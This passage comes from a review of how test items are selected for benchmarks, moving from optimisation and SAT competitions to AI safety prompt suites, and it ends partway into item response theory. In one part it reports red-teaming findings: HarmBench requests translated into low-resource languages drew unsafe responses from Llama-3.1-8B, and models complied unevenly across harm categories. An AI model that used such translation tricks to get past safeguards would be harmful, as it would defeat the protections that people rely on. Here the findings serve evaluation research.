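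A selector scores 100% if it always picks the best algorithm for each function, and 0% if it does no better than always using the algorithm with the best average. A negative score means that using the selector is worse than not having one. With 120 two-dimensional functions in each training set, the average scores were:

| Training set | Random test sets of 120 | Diverse test sets of 120 | All functions not used in training |
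|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 35% | 22% |
| Diverse | 11% | 38% | 11% |
| BBOB | −159% | −60% | −168% |

Selectors trained on diverse sets of functions did slightly better on diverse tests than those trained on random sets, but scored only about half as much on random tests and on the functions not used in training. They did better on the original BBOB functions, averaging about 18% against 5%. Their results were also less repeatable. On the functions not used in training, the ten selectors with diverse training sets scored between −11% and 25%, compared with 14% to 31% for the ten with random sets. With only 24 training functions, random training sets were better even for the diverse tests.

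Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the match between training and test problems matters, not the diversity of the training problems. Larger training sets reduced the harm from a mismatch. The researchers also acknowledge that people often don't know what kinds of problem they will face, and sometimes have only one problem to solve. A random sample from a generator represents the problems that generator produces, which may be no closer to actual use than a diverse sample is. Benchmark designers face the same conflict between diverse and representative sets.

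Benjamins, Cenikj and colleagues (2024) had more success with SELECTOR's graph rules in *Instance Selection for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to adjust an algorithm's settings while it runs, and used the model's actions and rewards on each problem as the features for choosing a smaller training set. This is no longer purely coverage-based selection, because the features come from the model's behaviour. On both of their benchmarks, a model retrained on the selected problems did better on new problems than one trained on the full set.

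They also trained models on random 10% samples, about the size of the selected sets, but the improvement they describe is over the full set. The best threshold and rule differed between the benchmarks. On one, the choice between dominating and independent sets mattered more than any other setting. That is surprising if they used the NetworkX routine, because it produces independent sets for both choices.

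Other researchers combine features with performance data from the start. Stripinis, Kudela and Paulavicius (2025), in *Two Novel Instance Selection Methods Combining Algorithm Performance and Landscape Analysis*, tested two such methods against four existing ones on DIRECTGOLib v2.0, a library of global optimisation problems. They report that their methods find representative problems with a wide range of characteristics. Showing that rankings based on those problems are steadier would require a further test.

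### Selection rules in solver competitions

Organisers of solver competitions choose problems under more pressure, because a high rank brings a solver attention and users. In a SAT competition, the programs determine whether a logical formula can be made true. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, measured how much the official rankings depended on which problems were used. The main track of the 2016 SAT Competition had 29 solvers and 500 problems. Removing any one of 164 of those problems would have changed the ranking, and removing any one of 36 would have changed the order of the top three.

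Fawcett and colleagues then simulated 10,000 repeats of the competition by drawing 500 problems at random from the original 500, allowing the same problem to come up more than once. The official winner came first in only 38% of the repeats, and 16 of the 29 solvers came first at least once. When they grouped solvers whose scores did not differ significantly, 17 shared first place. This kind of resampling would have given SELECTOR a useful baseline.

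A large set of problems does not guarantee a stable ranking when the contestants perform similarly. But in one image-recognition contest with four entrants, removing any one of the 1,000 image categories did not change the ranking.

Competition organisers mostly seek variety by looking at where problems come from instead of measuring their features. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for solvers of a related kind of logical constraint, sorts problems into domains, usually by the directory they came in. According to PB26's *Benchmarks selection*, the organisers then draw 10 or 15 problems at random from each domain that has enough. This is a form of coverage that uses domain labels instead of distances between problems. The organisers also limit each submitter to 5% of the problems so that nobody has too much influence on the results. Coverage in feature space would not prevent this, since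 a submitter could contribute many diverse problems that all happen to suit one solver.

Difficulty is the other main criterion, and organisers judge it by running earlier solvers. In the 2012 SAT Challenge, they used the five best solvers from the previous competition. They aimed for a set with half medium and half hard problems, and no more than 10% from any one source (Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2013, *Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers*). Medium problems were those that all five solvers could solve within the time limit. At least one solver failed to solve each hard problem in that time, but at least one could solve it within three times the limit. The medium problems help to rank weaker solvers, and the hard ones separate the strongest. Problems that every solver or no solver can solve don't affect a ranking based on the number solved.

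Selecting problems by how difficult solvers find them is response-based selection, and it depends on which solvers are available. PB26 notes that a problem is easy only relative to a particular algorithm. Its organisers classed a problem as easy if every solver in a small group could finish it within 60 seconds. They included two of the previous year's lowest-ranked general solvers in that group to avoid judging difficulty only by the strongest. By this standard, 35.5% of the available problems in one track were easy, and the organisers capped easy problems at 20% of the selected set.

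Other rules deal with problems that contestants may have seen before. The SAT Competition requires each main-track team to submit 20 new problems (*Benchmarks* page). At least ten must be too hard for an older solver, MiniSat, to finish in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. In *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) instead draw problems at random from the previous year's public library, so that all contestants have had a similar chance to see them. They also reduced the number of problems, because the 2025 competition had used almost ten years of processor time.

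Hoos and colleagues object to using the source of a problem as a measure of variety, because two problems from different sources can be more alike than two from the same one. They propose a method that removes problems that are too easy or too hard for a group of strong solvers and clusters the rest by their measured features. It then draws problems according to a chosen distribution of difficulty and rejects any from a cluster that already has its maximum share. The limit prevents a common type of problem from dominating, but it doesn't guarantee a place for every type. In one test, a cluster with 141 problems in the original collection had only one in the selected set.

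The researchers tested the selected sets by using them to tune the settings of a solver called clasp, then running the tuned solver on the full collection. The score was average running time with a heavy penalty for unsolved problems, so lower is better. On SAT problems from practical applications, clasp scored 4,629 with its default settings and 4,162 after tuning on the full collection. Tuning on 200 problems selected to follow a normal distribution of difficulty, with most of medium difficulty, lowered the score to 3,997. With a log-normal distribution, the score was 4,683, slightly worse than with the default settings.

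## What can stand in for problem features when the item is a safety prompt

Landscape features are computed by sampling a function, but a safety prompt is text and has no function to sample. Its features have to come from a person's classification or from a language model. Researchers have used four kinds: harm categories, text embeddings, a language model's internal activations, and ratings of the abilities a task demands.

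For coverage to be meaningful, these features have to be independent, stable and relevant. They are independent if an evaluator can compute them without running the ranked models. Otherwise the selection becomes response-based. They are stable if their values stay the same over time, so that a model tested next year gets items chosen using the same feature values. They are relevant if a model tends to treat prompts with similar features in the same way. Relevance is the hardest of the three. Prompt length, for example, is independent and stable but probably not relevant.

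### Lists of harms

The simplest feature of a safety prompt is the type of harm it involves. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) arranges the risks named in eight government regulations and 16 company policies as a tree, with four broad areas that divide into 16, then 45, then 314 categories. One could measure the distance between two prompts by how far up the tree one must go to reach a category that contains both. Hate speech about age would then be close to hate speech about occupation, and further from a request to decide on a loan.

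Language models drafted the prompts for each category and people edited them, so each prompt's place in the tree was known from the start. This makes the feature independent, although Claude 3 Opus helped draft the prompts and was also one of the models ranked.

Stability is harder to achieve because the categories follow policies, which change. For example, OpenAI removed military uses from its policy in January 2024, and newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category. Zeng and colleagues plan to update the categories regularly. An evaluator could freeze the 2024 tree, but it would gradually stop matching the policies it was based on.

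Models can also respond very differently to prompts in the same category. Most models refused to write hate speech about age, but many often complied when the target was an occupation or genetic information. Differences shared equally by all models would not change a ranking, but some were specific to one model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at refusing requests for medical advice than for legal advice, although both fall under advice in regulated industries. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but not political advertisements. If an evaluator used only one prompt from each of the 45 categories, a model's rank could depend on the choice of prompts.

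Even the 314 narrowest categories don't capture every difference between prompts. Zeng and colleagues rewrote their prompts in uncommon dialects, or added an appeal to authority, to make models more likely to comply, but the tree puts a prompt and its rewritten versions in the same category.

### A map of five safety suites

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to map the prompts in five suites: AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each suite. After removing unusually long prompts, they embedded the rest, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and divided the points into clusters.

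The silhouette score was best with six clusters. The elbow method, which finds the point where adding clusters stops making the groups much tighter, gave five. Bennion and colleagues chose six, partly because AEGIS 2.0's list of harms had led them to expect a higher number. They then showed GPT-4 four prompts from each cluster and had it choose labels from that list. The five labels they name are hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The sixth is presumably controlled substances, which they mention as a neighbour of criminal planning.

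GretelAI's prompts concentrate on privacy and cover suicide less, while WildGuardMix's concentrate on self-harm. Bennion and colleagues show this on a plot but don't give the number of prompts per cluster, so it is hard to tell how few the sparse areas contain. AEGIS 2.0 has 12 core categories, so at least half of them have no cluster of their own. Prompts about those harms may be missing, or they may be in a neighbouring cluster.

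To test how much the method mattered, Bennion and colleagues also compared two embedding models (MiniLM and MPNet), two ways of reducing the dimensions (UMAP and t-SNE) and two measures of distance. Several combinations had similar silhouette scores, so they picked the fastest, MiniLM with UMAP and straight-line distance, which scored 0.47. But combinations with similar scores can still group the prompts differently, and they do not report how often the groupings agreed. UMAP can also distort distances, as they acknowledge, so the reduction to two dimensions may have created some of the separation between clusters.

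Prompt length may also influence the map. The median prompt is more than 700 characters long in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 in the other three suites. GretelAI and WildGuardMix also stand out for their subject matter, so the map may partly reflect style.

Embeddings are independent if the embedding model is not one of the models being ranked. They are stable if everyone uses the same version of the embedding model, but the clusters are not stable, because adding a sixth suite could change all of them. Bennion and colleagues did not run any models on the prompts, so they did not test relevance.

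*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that embeddings can stand in for problem features, although the study embedded responses instead of prompts. It tested whether safe responses lie closer than unsafe ones to the average safe response, using prompts that had received both kinds of response so that differences in topic would not affect the comparison. On human-labelled data, the chance that a random safe response was closer to that average than a random unsafe one was between 0.457 and 0.545 across four embedding models, including MiniLM and MPNet, where guessing would give 0.5. On one of the two datasets, response length predicted safety better than closeness did.

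The embeddings did contain some information about safety. When Kadadekar scored responses along the line from the average unsafe response to the average safe one, the results rose to between 0.588 and 0.738. But finding that line requires labelled examples of safe and unsafe responses. Coverage-based selection normally uses plain distance, which seems to reflect topic much more than safety.

This could be a serious problem for over-refusal suites such as XSTest, where a harmless prompt may share most of its wording with an unsafe one. Their embeddings are probably close together, yet a good model should answer the harmless prompt and refuse the unsafe one. Only running models on the prompts can show how well embedding distance predicts how models behave.

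### Features inside a language model

Another option is to describe a prompt by a language model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, does this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct the activity at one layer from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. The Qwen dictionaries contain roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active at once. Some features have a recognisable meaning. For instance, suppressing one associated with Chinese stopped a model from slipping into Chinese while answering in English.

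The Qwen researchers describe each prompt by the features active at its last token (a word or part of a word). A suite's footprint is the set of all features that at least one of its prompts activates. They use this to measure redundancy. For a suite with *N* prompts and *F* features in its footprint, let *c*ₙ be the average share of the footprint that *n* random prompts cover. The redundancy is

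(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N) / *F*.

It is high when a few prompts already cover most of the footprint, and when the footprint is small for the number of prompts. Here are two imaginary suites with four prompts each:

| Suite | Share covered by 1, 2, 3 and 4 prompts | Features | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts activate the same two features | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Each prompt activates two features of its own | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 0.31 |

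This measure doesn't need any model to answer a question, yet it correlated strongly with how well random subsets of a suite preserved the suite's ranking of 26 models, averaged over all subset sizes. Across 17 suites, Spearman's rho was about 0.85.

However, the suites tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, not safety. The 26 models were pre-training checkpoints that differed in training length and data mix, so their order may be easier to preserve than that of finished models with different safety training. Because the subsets were random, the result shows which suites can be cut without losing fidelity, but not whether choosing prompts by their features works better than choosing them at random.

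There is also some evidence that the features are relevant, at least for whole suites. Across 28 pairs of suites, pairs whose footprints overlapped more tended to give models more similar scores. The correlation was 0.68, and it rose to 0.76 after the researchers adjusted for the models' general ability.

Stability is a weakness because each dictionary belongs to one layer of one model, so a new model needs a new dictionary. Evaluators could keep using an old Qwen model, since its weights are public, but they would also keep its limitations. In *Qwen-Scope*, features that identified toxic text in English worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Amharic. A harmful request and its translation might therefore end up far apart on the map. Other work, such as *RACC* (2026), instead uses model activations to measure how thoroughly a set of tests probes one model for failures.

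### The abilities a task demands

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes items by what it takes to solve them. GPT-4o uses written rubrics to rate each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. On the attention scale, for example, asking whether Madrid is the capital of Spain rates a 0, and finding all the vowels in a sentence rates a 2.

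Scales++ reduces the 16 ratings to three dimensions, clusters the items and picks the most central item in each cluster. It then combines two estimates of a model's score on the full suite. The first averages the model's results on the chosen items, weighted by cluster size. The second predicts its results on the remaining items from how its success changes as each demand increases. Unlike SELECTOR, which counts every cluster equally, Scales++ restores the suite's original proportions. Its estimate is therefore meant to match the full-suite score, including the effect of any imbalance in the suite.

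Bean and colleagues tested Scales++ on six suites with 28,659 items in total. Using 143 items, it estimated models' overall scores with an average error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for random selection. The random baseline is suspicious because it stayed near 8 points when the sample was four times as large, although random error should have halved. If the overall score is the share of items passed, an estimate from 143 random items should be off by no more than about 3.3 points on average. The real advantage of the ratings may therefore be small.

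TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is the only one of the six suites close to safety. On this suite, the average error was 8.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a response-based method. Bean and colleagues did not test any suite of harmful requests.

The ratings are independent of the ranked models' answers, and fixed rubrics should keep them fairly stable, although a model other than GPT-4o might apply the rubrics differently. But the ratings may not be relevant for harmful requests, because they measure how hard it would be to comply, while a refusal suite tests whether the model is willing to. A question about storing a toxic chemical safely and a request for help poisoning someone with it could require much the same knowledge, in which case their ratings would be similar. The approach looks more promising for honesty tests, since one of the 16 demands is knowing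 what one does and doesn't know.

### Harms that nobody has written a prompt for

A map built from existing prompts shows which topics their authors have covered. An empty area might represent an untested harm or a combination of topics that nobody would ask about. An untested harm may also leave no empty area. For example, a new type of fraud could fall among hundreds of existing fraud prompts, and a selection method would treat it as already covered.

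Researchers in optimisation can create test problems to fill gaps in coverage. In *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, Muñoz and Smith-Miles evolved new formulas to fill empty parts of their map of the BBOB functions. Nobody had to think of the functions in advance, because any formula that gives a number for every allowed input is a valid optimisation problem, and a program can compute its features to confirm where it lies on the map. The new functions were more diverse than the originals, and some were harder for three leading algorithms, although they were not typical of known problems.

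A language model can now do some of this work. In *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties*, Skvorc, van Stein and colleagues (2026) used one to write functions from plain-language descriptions of their properties, such as having many valleys. Their system penalised functions whose features were too similar to those of others in the same batch. A separate check of the two-dimensional functions confirmed that many had the intended shape.

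Safety researchers can't do quite the same. A point in embedding space may not correspond to any sentence, and no program can confirm that a new sentence describes a real harm, because that depends on people and circumstances. *Qwen-Scope* comes closest. It used a judge model to identify features relevant to safety, then looked for those that a sample of existing safety data didn't activate. GPT-4 wrote prompts for these missing features, and only prompts that activated their intended features were kept. The new data covered 99.74% of the target features. But it was meant for training models, not testing them, and the targets included only concepts that Qwen already represented and the judge considered relevant.

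Lists of harms can reveal another kind of gap, because a category can be listed before anyone writes a prompt for it. Zeng and colleagues checked three other suites against their own 45 mid-level categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as judging whether someone should get a loan, even though regulations in the EU, the US and China all address it.

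Someone still has to name the harm categories first. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that testers who work from a fixed list of harms rarely find what the list leaves out, and that automated search has the same limitation. Gaikwad compares this to cryptography, where academics spent about two decades judging systems by their mathematics while nearly all cash-machine fraud exploited faulty implementation and human procedures.

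Gaikwad also translated 75 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses in English but 35 out of 375 in the other languages. A small classifier labelled the responses and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rate is uncertain. The requests were for the same harms in every language, so a map based on type of harm would have shown no gap. Once a person had thought of varying the language, the whole test ran automatically on a laptop in about two hours.

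Few benchmarks test for risks their designers did not anticipate. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. Without that information, it is easier to mistake an untested area for a safe one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns against this error.

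## Selecting diverse prompts and what it does to language-model rankings

SELECTOR's graph method needs only a list of numbers for each item and a measure of distance, so it can run on text embeddings as well as on landscape features. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) used it to choose prompts for ranking language models. Two of them had also worked on SELECTOR. They wanted cheaper benchmarks, so they mainly tested fidelity, meaning whether a small subset ranks models in the same order as the full set. They also compared the selected subsets with random ones of the same size and tested whether neighbouring items are redundant, neither of which the SELECTOR experiment did.

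### From prompts to a ranking

The researchers embed each prompt and link every pair within a threshold distance of each other. They then use a solver to search for the largest set of prompts with no links between them, and rank the models by average accuracy on that set.

SELECTOR accepted any maximal independent set, even if a larger one existed. Kjorvezir and colleagues instead look for a maximum independent set, which is the largest possible. In the earlier example with problems A to F, that is either of the two sets of four. Finding a maximum set can take impractically long on a big graph, but an exact solver took at most two minutes for 1,000 prompts.

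The threshold is a percentile of the distances between pairs of prompts. At the 20th percentile, the program links the closest fifth of all pairs, so in a benchmark of 1,000 prompts the average prompt has about 200 neighbours. The researchers call linked prompts semantically redundant, but most of those 200 neighbours can't be near-copies.

They tested the method on GPQA (446 graduate-level science questions), IFEval (541 instruction-following tests), MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions in 14 subjects) and Omni-MATH (1,000 olympiad-level problems). The results of 66 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro, came from an existing HELM leaderboard. They used six embedding models, three distance measures, six thresholds, four solvers and two ways of handling long prompts, for 2,558 configurations in total.

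All four benchmarks test capability. No published study appears to have pooled safety suites, selected prompts by coverage alone and compared the resulting rankings, so the evidence on safety is still by analogy. Kjorvezir and colleagues also shrank each benchmark separately, whereas SELECTOR pooled five suites, so their experiment can't show whether coverage makes different suites agree on rankings.

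### Repeatability with a fixed graph

Two of the solvers make random choices, so the researchers ran each with five random seeds. Kendall's W across the five rankings averaged 0.950, and it was at least 0.90 in 84.9% of the configurations that used these solvers.

This is a narrow kind of repeatability, because all five runs use the same prompts, embeddings and graph, and search for that graph's largest independent set. An exact solver that returned the same set every time would score a perfect 1, whether or not the ranking was trustworthy. Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that a single published subset is therefore stable, but so is a random subset once it is published.

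The researchers compared each configuration with the full benchmark. Comparing configurations with each other would be more informative, because it would show what happens when two evaluators make different but reasonable choices, such as different embedding models. Each benchmark has about 640 configurations, and the researchers warn that somebody could search through them for one that favours a particular model. They recommend that benchmark curators fix and disclose the configuration before testing any models.

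### How much of the full ranking survives

Fidelity depended mostly on the threshold. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with random subsets of about the same size for comparison:

| Threshold (percentile) | Prompts kept | Rho with full ranking, selected | Rho with full ranking, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 231 | 0.978 | 0.987 |
| 20th | 154 | 0.967 | 0.975 |
| 50th | 68 | 0.920 | 0.945 |
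| 80th | 28 | 0.815 | 0.911 |
| 90th | 17 | 0.750 | 0.826 |
| 95th | 11 | 0.672 | 0.811 |

At the two mildest thresholds, the method removed between 64% and 82% of the prompts and kept rho at about 0.97 or 0.98. With 66 models, even a rho of 0.978 corresponds to a typical shift of four places, and a rho of 0.672 corresponds to a typical shift of about 15.

The wide spread in the models' scores also makes a high rho easier to get. On GPQA, the weakest model answered 17% of the questions correctly and the strongest 80%, and almost any sensible subset will put those two in the right order. A safety evaluator is more likely to be comparing a few leading models with similar scores.

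Kjorvezir and colleagues separately compared the top five models before and after pruning, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. This overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, if four models match and 3/7, or 0.43, if three match. The average fell from 0.68 at the 10th percentile to 0.29 at the 95th. The mildest pruning therefore typically replaced one of the top five, and the harshest replaced two or three.

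### Selected subsets against random ones

The random column in the table isn't quite a fair comparison. Each random subset had the average size for its benchmark and threshold, while the selected subsets varied in size, and very small subsets do disproportionately badly. So for each of the 2,558 selected subsets, the researchers also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size.

The median configuration fell at the 15.6th percentile of its random subsets, so about 84% of those subsets matched the full ranking better. Only 15% of configurations did at least as well as their median random subset, compared with the 50% expected if coverage made no difference, and 31% fell below the fifth percentile, compared with an expected 5%. Many configurations are minor variations on one another, so they amount to far fewer than 2,558 independent tests, but the results give little sign that coverage helped.

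The gap is small when pruning is mild. For the configuration that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend, which uses the 20th percentile, the results were:

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rho, selected | Rho, random | Top-five overlap, selected | Top-five overlap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| IFEval | 200 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
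| Omni-MATH | 332 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

This configuration keeps an average of 233 prompts, compared with 154 across all configurations at the same threshold, and the larger number probably explains part of its high rho. The researchers also chose the configuration based on how well it preserved the models' rankings, so its settings depend on model results even though the method selects prompts without them.

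The selected subsets were more even across categories than 96% of same-size random subsets on GPQA, 92% on MMLU-Pro and over 99% on Omni-MATH (IFEval has no categories). The balance is still rough. On MMLU-Pro, where an equal share would be 7.1%, mathematics fell from 12.5% to 5.6% of the prompts while biology rose from 5.9% to 12.3%, so biology ended up about as over-represented as mathematics had been. Business, already below an equal share, fell by half.

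The coverage-based subsets' lower fidelity doesn't seem to come from balancing the subjects. If it did, it could be a good sign, because a subset that corrects an imbalance should rank models differently from the unbalanced original. But the researchers also drew random subsets with equal numbers from each category, as far as the categories allowed. These were more balanced than the coverage-based subsets on all three benchmarks, and they matched the full ranking equally well or slightly better. For a safety suite that already has harm categories, drawing equally from each is also a simpler way to get balance.

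Balancing probably changed so little because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, analysed the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older knowledge test, and found that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variation. New weights can reorder models only if the models have different strengths, as Models A and B did in the fraud and privacy example. Safety results may well be less uniform, as the model-specific gaps on AIR-Bench suggest, so balancing could matter more for them.

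Coverage-based selection also distorted the scores. On Omni-MATH, the recommended subset preserved the ranking but missed the models' full-benchmark accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for random subsets. Such an error is harmless if all the models' scores shift by similar amounts and people only want the ranking, but it is a problem if they read the score as a failure rate.

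The same pattern appears with other methods that favour variety. Kjorvezir and colleagues tried two besides independent sets, one of which repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen. At the 20th percentile, all three methods had an average rho of 0.982 or 0.983, compared with 0.987 for picking the most central prompt of each cluster and 0.986 for random selection. At the 80th percentile, the three scored between 0.900 and 0.909, and the other two about 0.93.

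### Whether similar prompts are interchangeable

Dropping a prompt because a similar one remains makes sense only if models perform similarly on both. To test this, the researchers paired each discarded prompt with the nearest kept prompt and measured each prompt's difficulty by the share of the 66 models that solved it. At the 20th percentile, the correlation between the two prompts' difficulties averaged 0.10 on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.21 on Omni-MATH. Even at 0.21, one prompt's difficulty explains only about 4% of the variation in the other's. Random pairs from the same category had correlations of 0.09 to 0.11, and completely random pairs had no correlation.

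Embeddings better predicted people's ratings of a problem's difficulty. On Omni-MATH, the official difficulty ratings of neighbouring problems correlated at 0.44. On GPQA, the correlation was 0.22 for ratings by the question writers but only 0.05 for ratings by the people who checked the questions.

Two prompts can be equally hard and still trip up different models, so the researchers also counted how often a model got both prompts right or both wrong. As a control, they replaced each neighbour with a random prompt of the same category and difficulty:

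| Benchmark | Same outcome on neighbours | Same outcome on matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Once category and difficulty are known, closeness in embedding space adds almost no information about which models will succeed. This weakens the main reason to prefer coverage-based selection to a random draw within categories.

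However, this result applies to prompts that are only loosely similar. On MMLU-Pro, 41% of the discarded prompts had a nearest neighbour from a different subject, so many of these pairs were far from duplicates. Safety suites such as AdvBench contain prompts that are far closer to each other, and models may treat those much more alike. Anyone with the item-level results for a safety suite could repeat the test with little effort.

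Even problems with similar wording can test different abilities. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example of two problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both concern the same three lockers, whose sizes are related by fractions. One gives the size of the smallest locker and asks for the largest, and the other does the reverse. Wang and colleagues treat the problems as redundant, but a model could work forwards correctly and still fail to work backwards. They also give an example of two problems on which models have similar results. One is about silver and gold pesos and the other is about marks in a history test, so no measure of wording would match them.

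The EssenceBench method filters prompts by both kinds of similarity, dropping a prompt if its text is too close to an earlier prompt's or if models' results on the two are too strongly correlated. A genetic algorithm then searches the remaining prompts for the subset that best predicts models' full scores. On GSM8K, 50 prompts chosen this way predicted those scores with a typical error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for random prompts. With 500 prompts, the errors were 0.4 and 1.0. The selection relies mostly on models' results, so this is weak evidence for coverage. Filtering reduced the error, especially for small subsets, but the researchers only tested removing both filters together, so the text filter may have contributed little.

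### Stand-ins instead of spread

Coverage can also mean that every item left out is similar to a selected one. *Facility location*, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, is a rule of this kind. It adds up each item's similarity to the closest selected item, across the full set, and aims for the selection with the highest total. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) applies this rule to prompts, using embeddings of each prompt and its reference answer but no model results.

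Independent sets and facility location treat unusual prompts differently. Suppose a pool contains six similar fraud prompts, three similar privacy prompts and one prompt unlike any other. An independent set would contain one fraud prompt, one privacy prompt and the unusual prompt. Facility location limited to two prompts would choose a fraud prompt and a privacy prompt, because those represent the most others.

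Smola used facility location to choose whole benchmarks, measuring similarity by the correlation between models' past scores. This makes the method response-based, although Smola calls it coverage. Smola tested how well a model's scores on the chosen benchmarks predicted its scores on the rest. On MMLU, one well-chosen subject explained 86% of the variance in the others, compared with 75% for a random subject. With five subjects the figures were 92% and 89%, so careful selection helped most when few subjects were chosen.

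On a less complete collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with only a third of the scores filled in, no selection rule did significantly better than random choice. Published safety results probably have similar gaps, since developers don't all run the same suites.

Smola also tried a rule that repeatedly adds the benchmark that the current selection predicts worst. This produces variety, but it did significantly worse than facility location in 15 of 32 comparisons and significantly better in none. A benchmark unlike all the others adds new information but doesn't represent any of them. This may also explain why spreading prompts out did slightly worse than drawing them at random.

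Stand-ins also have to be chosen from a pool that includes the kind of benchmark they represent. When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection process, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than random ones did. A selection made from capability benchmarks therefore can't be expected to cover safety.

### Models stronger than those used for selection

Evaluators mostly want to rank new models, which are often better than the ones whose results guided the selection of test items. Wang and colleagues tested EssenceBench on models in the same score range as those they had fitted it to, so their results don't cover this case. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*.

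They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one test, the earlier models and the new ones were random samples of the same group. In the other, the earlier models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%. These are the average errors for five of the methods, in percentage points:

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
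|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Items from clusters of earlier results, weighted by cluster | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Clusters combined with a model of item difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression uses results from earlier models to predict a model's full score from its score on the 50 items. For models similar to the earlier ones, it beat most methods that choose their items carefully, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the choice of items matters relatively little. For stronger models, the learned relationship no longer held, and the regression's error was about three times that of a plain average.

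AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) uses earlier results more cautiously. Suppose a new model gets 60% on 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. A predictor based on earlier models' results gives 70% for those 50 items and 66% for the other 950. The sample therefore looks four points easier than the rest, and AIPW lowers the estimate by 95% of that difference, to 56.2%. The 70% prediction was ten points too high, but this doesn't matter because AIPW uses only the difference between the two predictions. For stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though by only 12.6% on average.

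The table shows errors in scores, and the damage to rankings could be smaller than it suggests, because a method that underestimated all the strong models by the same amount would preserve their order. Choosing whole benchmarks also seems more robust than choosing items. Smola found that five benchmarks chosen by facility location gave the best predictions in two of three tests on models that appeared after the selection, and came close to the best in the other.

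Coverage-based selection and random sampling both avoid the problem because they use no data from earlier models. Kjorvezir and colleagues compared both with anchor points, a response-based method, on randomly held-out models. At the 20th percentile, the average rho was 0.971 for anchor points, 0.979 for coverage and 0.983 for random subsets. Evaluators with some money to spare can simply use a larger random sample. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a random sample of 100 items had an average error of 3.1 points on stronger models, lower than any method achieved with 50.

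## Selecting safety items by how earlier models answered them

Choosing prompts to cover a wide range of meanings preserved rankings slightly less well than choosing them at random. In 2026, two research teams tried the alternative, response-based selection, on safety suites. This method chooses items by how earlier models answered them. Coverage-based selection lacks such direct evidence from safety tests.

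### How much one answer reveals

Both teams used item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same table of answers. Here the test-takers are AI models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ responds safely to an item is

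*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination *a* determines how steeply that chance rises with ability near *b*. Software fits the abilities, difficulties and discriminations to the answers, usually on a scale where the models' abilities have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1.

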